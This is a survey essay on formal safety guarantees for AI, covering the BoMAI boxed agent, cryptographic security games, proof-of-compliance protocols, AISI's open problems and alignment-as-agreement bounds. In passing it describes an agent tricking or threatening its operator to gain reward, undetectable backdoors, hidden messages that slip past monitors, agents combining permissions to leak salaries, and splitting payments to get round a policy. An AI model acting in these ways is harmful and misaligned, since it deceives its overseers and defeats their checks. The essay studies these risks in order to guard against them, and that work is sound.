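BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence) is an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and the agent maximises only the current episode's reward. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends at once and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps.

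Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent earns about 0.7 per step, or about 70 for the whole episode. If it persuades the operator to leave after step 40, the episode ends with a reward of about 28, and nothing the operator does outside can add to that. Taking over the world is therefore useless to this agent, even if it is capable of it.

The agent still has to learn that this is how its world works. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), the longer version by the same three authors, describes two hypotheses that would fit the agent's experience equally well. The first is that the reward is the number the operator typed, and the second is that it is the number stored in a certain memory cell, which someone could alter after the door opens. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, the agent has no evidence against the second hypothesis. Under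 that hypothesis, it might get more reward by tricking the operator into arranging the tampering.

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. To favour benign models, they penalise memory. Each hypothesis is a program with a limited work tape for use during an episode and an unlimited one for use between episodes. A benign model can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and update it afterwards. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to track them during the episode, which should take extra memory. The prior multiplies a hypothesis's weight by a constant $\beta$, less than 1, for every extra cell of the limited tape. If the harmful model needs 50 more cells than the benign one, its relative weight falls by a factor of $2^{50}$ when $\beta = 1/2$, and $10^{50}$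 when $\beta = 1/10$.

Their safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\Pr\big[\text{there is an episode } i_0 \text{ after which every model the agent uses is benign}\big] = 1.$$

"Unambitious in the limit" thus involves two limits. For any tolerated chance of failure $\delta > 0$, a severe enough memory penalty gives a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the agent is unambitious from some episode $i_0$ onward. Nobody can calculate $i_0$. Goldwasser and Micali had a similar worry about guarantees that hold only for keys longer than some unknown length, but the problem is more serious here because an agent might do irreversible harm before episode $i_0$.

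Cohen and colleagues admit that they can make only informal claims about that period. They expect the agent to learn very early that an open door means no more reward, since a human can demonstrate it, and well before the agent understands the outside world well enough to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but they don't prove it.

In the long run, the agent also collects at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor chooses the agent's actions in some episodes, with a probability that rises with how much the agent expects to learn. Because the agent starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so this probability falls towards zero.

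The safety theorem depends mainly on two assumptions, one of which is that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence for this, which they rightly call preliminary, from ten small control problems on a public leaderboard. Neural networks for problems with more variables tended to be wider, with the widest layer ranging from 8 units for a problem with three variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But the widest layer for another problem with 24 variables had only 400 units, and no pair of problems tested the relevant case, in which one world contains the other plus something extra.

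The other assumption is that the true world, including the operator, is among the agent's hypotheses. This makes the agent intractable, because it has to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. It also makes the bounds enormous, because the limit on how much the agent explores is inversely proportional to the prior weight of the true world. If that weight is $2^{-1000}$, the limit contains a factor of about $10^{301}$, the same $2^K$ factor that undermined the guarantees for approximate prediction. A more severe memory penalty generally raises the limit further, because the true world needs memory too.

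Cohen and colleagues call their agent "wildly intractable" and compare it to the exhaustive search that came before modern chess programs. Judged by the six requirements, though, their construction is closer to a cryptographic definition than anything else in the AIXI tradition. It has a protected property, a limited channel between the agent and the world, a tolerated probability of failure, and an assumption about memory that plays the role of a hardness assumption. The proof shows that an agent with a harmful model would contradict that assumption. The construction has no compute bound and does not specify when the guarantee starts to apply.

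Unambitiousness is also much narrower than alignment. An unambitious agent is indifferent to the outside world, so it won't try to avoid harming it. It has a reason to give convincing answers, but these will be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. It might even threaten the operator to get a higher reward. The paper's answer is that the operator could defeat any such threat by doing nothing once outside, which assumes the operator stays calm.

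### Security games for AI systems

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) start from cryptography instead. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, they write definitions for language models and for agents, which they describe as systems that output code to run in some environment. They model any such system as two algorithms, one that learns from data and one that answers prompts.

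Villa and colleagues' definition has two games. In the completeness game, nobody attacks, and the system has to do what its specification requires. In the security game, an attacker with stated powers tries to make it fail. These powers include seeing the model's internals and inserting material into the training data or the text the model reads when it answers. Each result is checked with a single test $\phi$, which can combine separate tests for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the modular version, they prove that guarantees about the parts combine into a guarantee about the whole. They also prove that the usual approach to keeping training data confidential conflicts with completeness. They advise keeping private data out of the training set, or showing the outputs of a model trained on it only to people allowed to see that data.

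The completeness game corrects an omission in the six requirements. A machine that ignores the message and transmits fresh coin tosses has perfect secrecy, but the receiver can't recover the message, so a cipher must also make recovery possible. Similarly, an AI system that always refuses to answer would pass many safety tests. Villa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that, when asked about the user's next meeting, gives the correct but useless reply that it is the one after the current meeting.

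That example also shows the definition's limits. Villa and colleagues write that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose system, and that harmlessness depends on the aims of whoever sets it. If a developer trains a model to tell people that elephants can fly, a result that does so meets the objectives. The definition therefore leaves the test $\phi$ for someone else to specify. It also assumes that the attacker is always an outsider. Villa and colleagues treat harm from the model itself as a safety matter, caused by its "inabilities", so a capable model that deliberately works against its users doesn't fit the security game very well.

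A security definition is much more precise when its test can be written as a program. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025) does this for rules about what an agent may do. The agent must attach to its actions a cryptographic proof that they comply with a written policy. An efficient attacker may request proofs for as many compliant actions as it likes, and the protocol is secure if the attacker has only a negligible chance of forging a proof of compliance. The protocol's security depends on the soundness of an existing proof system, though the paper only sketches the reduction.

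This proof system has an entry in every row of the table of requirements, but the property it guarantees is narrow. Suppose the policy allows only payments below $500 to approved suppliers. The proof system can stop an agent from paying $5,000 at once, but it can't stop the agent from paying an approved supplier $499 a hundred times unless the policy also forbids that.

Other work on agents' security mostly describes what is missing. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that every provable defence relies on some assumption, such as the difficulty of factoring or hardware that the attacker can't tamper with, and that it is unclear what this assumption could be for AI agents. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines security using idealised judges that real systems have to approximate, but leaves open how good the approximation must be.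 *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls for a formal language for agents' behaviour, a model of the adversary and theorems about combining secure parts. Combination is difficult because agents that are harmless alone can do harm together. For example, if one agent may read the payroll but not send email, and another may send email but not read the payroll, together they can publish everyone's salary.

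The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is interested in the case that Villa and colleagues leave out, where the model itself may be the adversary. AISI's research agenda *Information Theory and Cryptography* lists two properties that researchers might try to define and guarantee. One is that a model's output contains no hidden messages, which matters because overseers want to monitor models by reading what they write. The other is that the model contains no backdoor, a trigger that makes it behave differently.

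In both cases cryptography may help the adversary. If the trigger is a random 128-bit string, testers have no better chance of finding it by trial than an attacker has of guessing the seed of the million-bit pad. Inspecting the network may not help either. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped define semantic security, and her colleagues showed in 2022 how to insert an undetectable backdoor, assuming a standard cryptographic problem is hard. AISI notes that their method needs a network with a special structure and asks whether a more general one exists. It also asks whether ordinary training could ever produce strong hidden codes, since the known methods need much deeper circuits than a language model normally uses. Because these problems are open, the agenda has adversaries and candidate properties but no finished definition.

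Developers can't wait for any of this, so they train models to give answers that score well for helpfulness and harmlessness, filter inputs and outputs, and limit agents' permissions. A safety case can combine these measures in one argument that names a property, lists the attackers and states an acceptable risk, which covers more of the requirements than AIXI does. But a safety case doesn't by itself supply a hardness assumption that outsiders can study independently of the product, or a reduction that covers untried attacks. If the argument relies on tests, it has the weakness Shannon saw in ciphers that had only survived the known attacks.

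### Alignment as agreement

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) defines alignment as approximate agreement. There are $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, and $M$ objectives, each a function that scores possible situations between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages. They succeed if, for every objective, any two of them end up with expected scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with probability above $1-\delta$. If a person expects an answer to score 0.80 for harmlessness and the machine expects 0.79, they agree to within 0.01.

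Nayebi proves that in some cases any method of reaching agreement needs at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits of communication, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Like Shannon's theorem about key length, this needs no unproved assumption. With 10 agents, 1,000 objectives, a tolerance of 0.01 and the constant set to one, it comes to about 660,000 bits, or less than a tenth of a megabyte. The bound becomes prohibitive only when the number of objectives or agents is enormous. Nayebi concludes that nobody can encode all human values and that designers should agree on a short list. The second half of this is sensible advice, but the first depends on how many separate objectives "all human values" would take, which the theorem doesn't determine.

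His general method for reaching agreement takes far more communication than the lower bound. In the same example, with $\delta = 0.1$ and constants again set to one, it could need about $10^{22}$ messages. Agents with limited computing power do worse still, since they have to estimate one another's beliefs by sampling. If they also have to be nearly indistinguishable from ideal reasoners, the bound for two agents, one objective and very loose tolerances of one half has about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound on one method, so a better method might avoid it.

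If two agents' beliefs differ only by a small amount $\nu$, a protocol based on sampling may need about $1/\nu$ samples to detect the difference. For example, a disagreement about events with a probability of one in a billion can take something like a billion samples to find. Nayebi infers that some exploitation of badly specified rewards is unavoidable in large worlds, and that overseers should concentrate on the situations where failure would be most dangerous. Li and Teng similarly propose giving rare tasks more weight in training.

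The model assumes that all agents report honestly and that no adversary interferes. This strengthens the lower bound, since deception could only make agreement harder to reach. The same assumption makes agreement a poor property for a security definition to protect. Two agents can agree on a terrible objective, and a machine that has persuaded its overseers to adopt its estimates satisfies the definition. Nayebi reports that his separate work identifies a small set of values sufficient for corrigibility, which would be closer to what a definition needs.

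### A draft specification

A bounded definition of alignment would have to cover the six requirements, as well as usefulness and how parts combine, which the security games introduced.

| Item | What the definition has to state | Nearest candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protected property | What the machine must not bring about, as judged by something it can't alter | Having no use for outside power; obeying written rules; corrigibility. None for a person's aims in general |
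| Usefulness | What the machine must still do when nobody attacks | Villa and colleagues' completeness game, once somebody supplies the test; doing at least as well as a human mentor |
| Attacker's access | What outsiders, other machines and the machine itself can see and change | Villa and colleagues' list, for outsiders; AISI's open problems, for the machine itself |
| Compute bounds | One limit for the machine and a lower one for the people who check it | Proof systems in which checking an answer costs much less than finding it |
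| Tolerated failure | A number that holds in the actual world from the first day of use | Forged proofs of compliance, at a chosen key length. None for conduct in general |
| Hardness assumption | A task that the machine can't do and that doesn't get in its overseers' way | The usual cryptographic assumptions, for locks and proofs. None for deception or planning |
| Reduction | How any machine that violates the property would yield a solution to that task | Forged proofs of compliance only |
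| Combination | When safe parts make a safe whole | Villa and colleagues' modular proof. None for several agents that delegate to one another |

The most serious gaps are the general property and the hardness assumption, and the second may be harder to fill than it looks. A cipher's designer can choose which hard problem to rely on, but limiting a machine's conduct requires a hard problem that the machine must solve before it can cause harm. Cryptography provides such problems when the harm requires breaking encryption or forging a signature. A machine that can cause the harm by persuading its operator doesn't need to solve any of them.

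The narrow properties might still combine into a broader guarantee. A designer could require that the machine obey written rules, contain no hidden trigger and have no use for outside power, define each requirement with its own security game and assumption, and then rely on a theorem about combining them. The result would cover only the harms the designer thought of, whereas semantic security covers every function of the message, including those no one has considered. Nobody has proposed a comparably general property of conduct.
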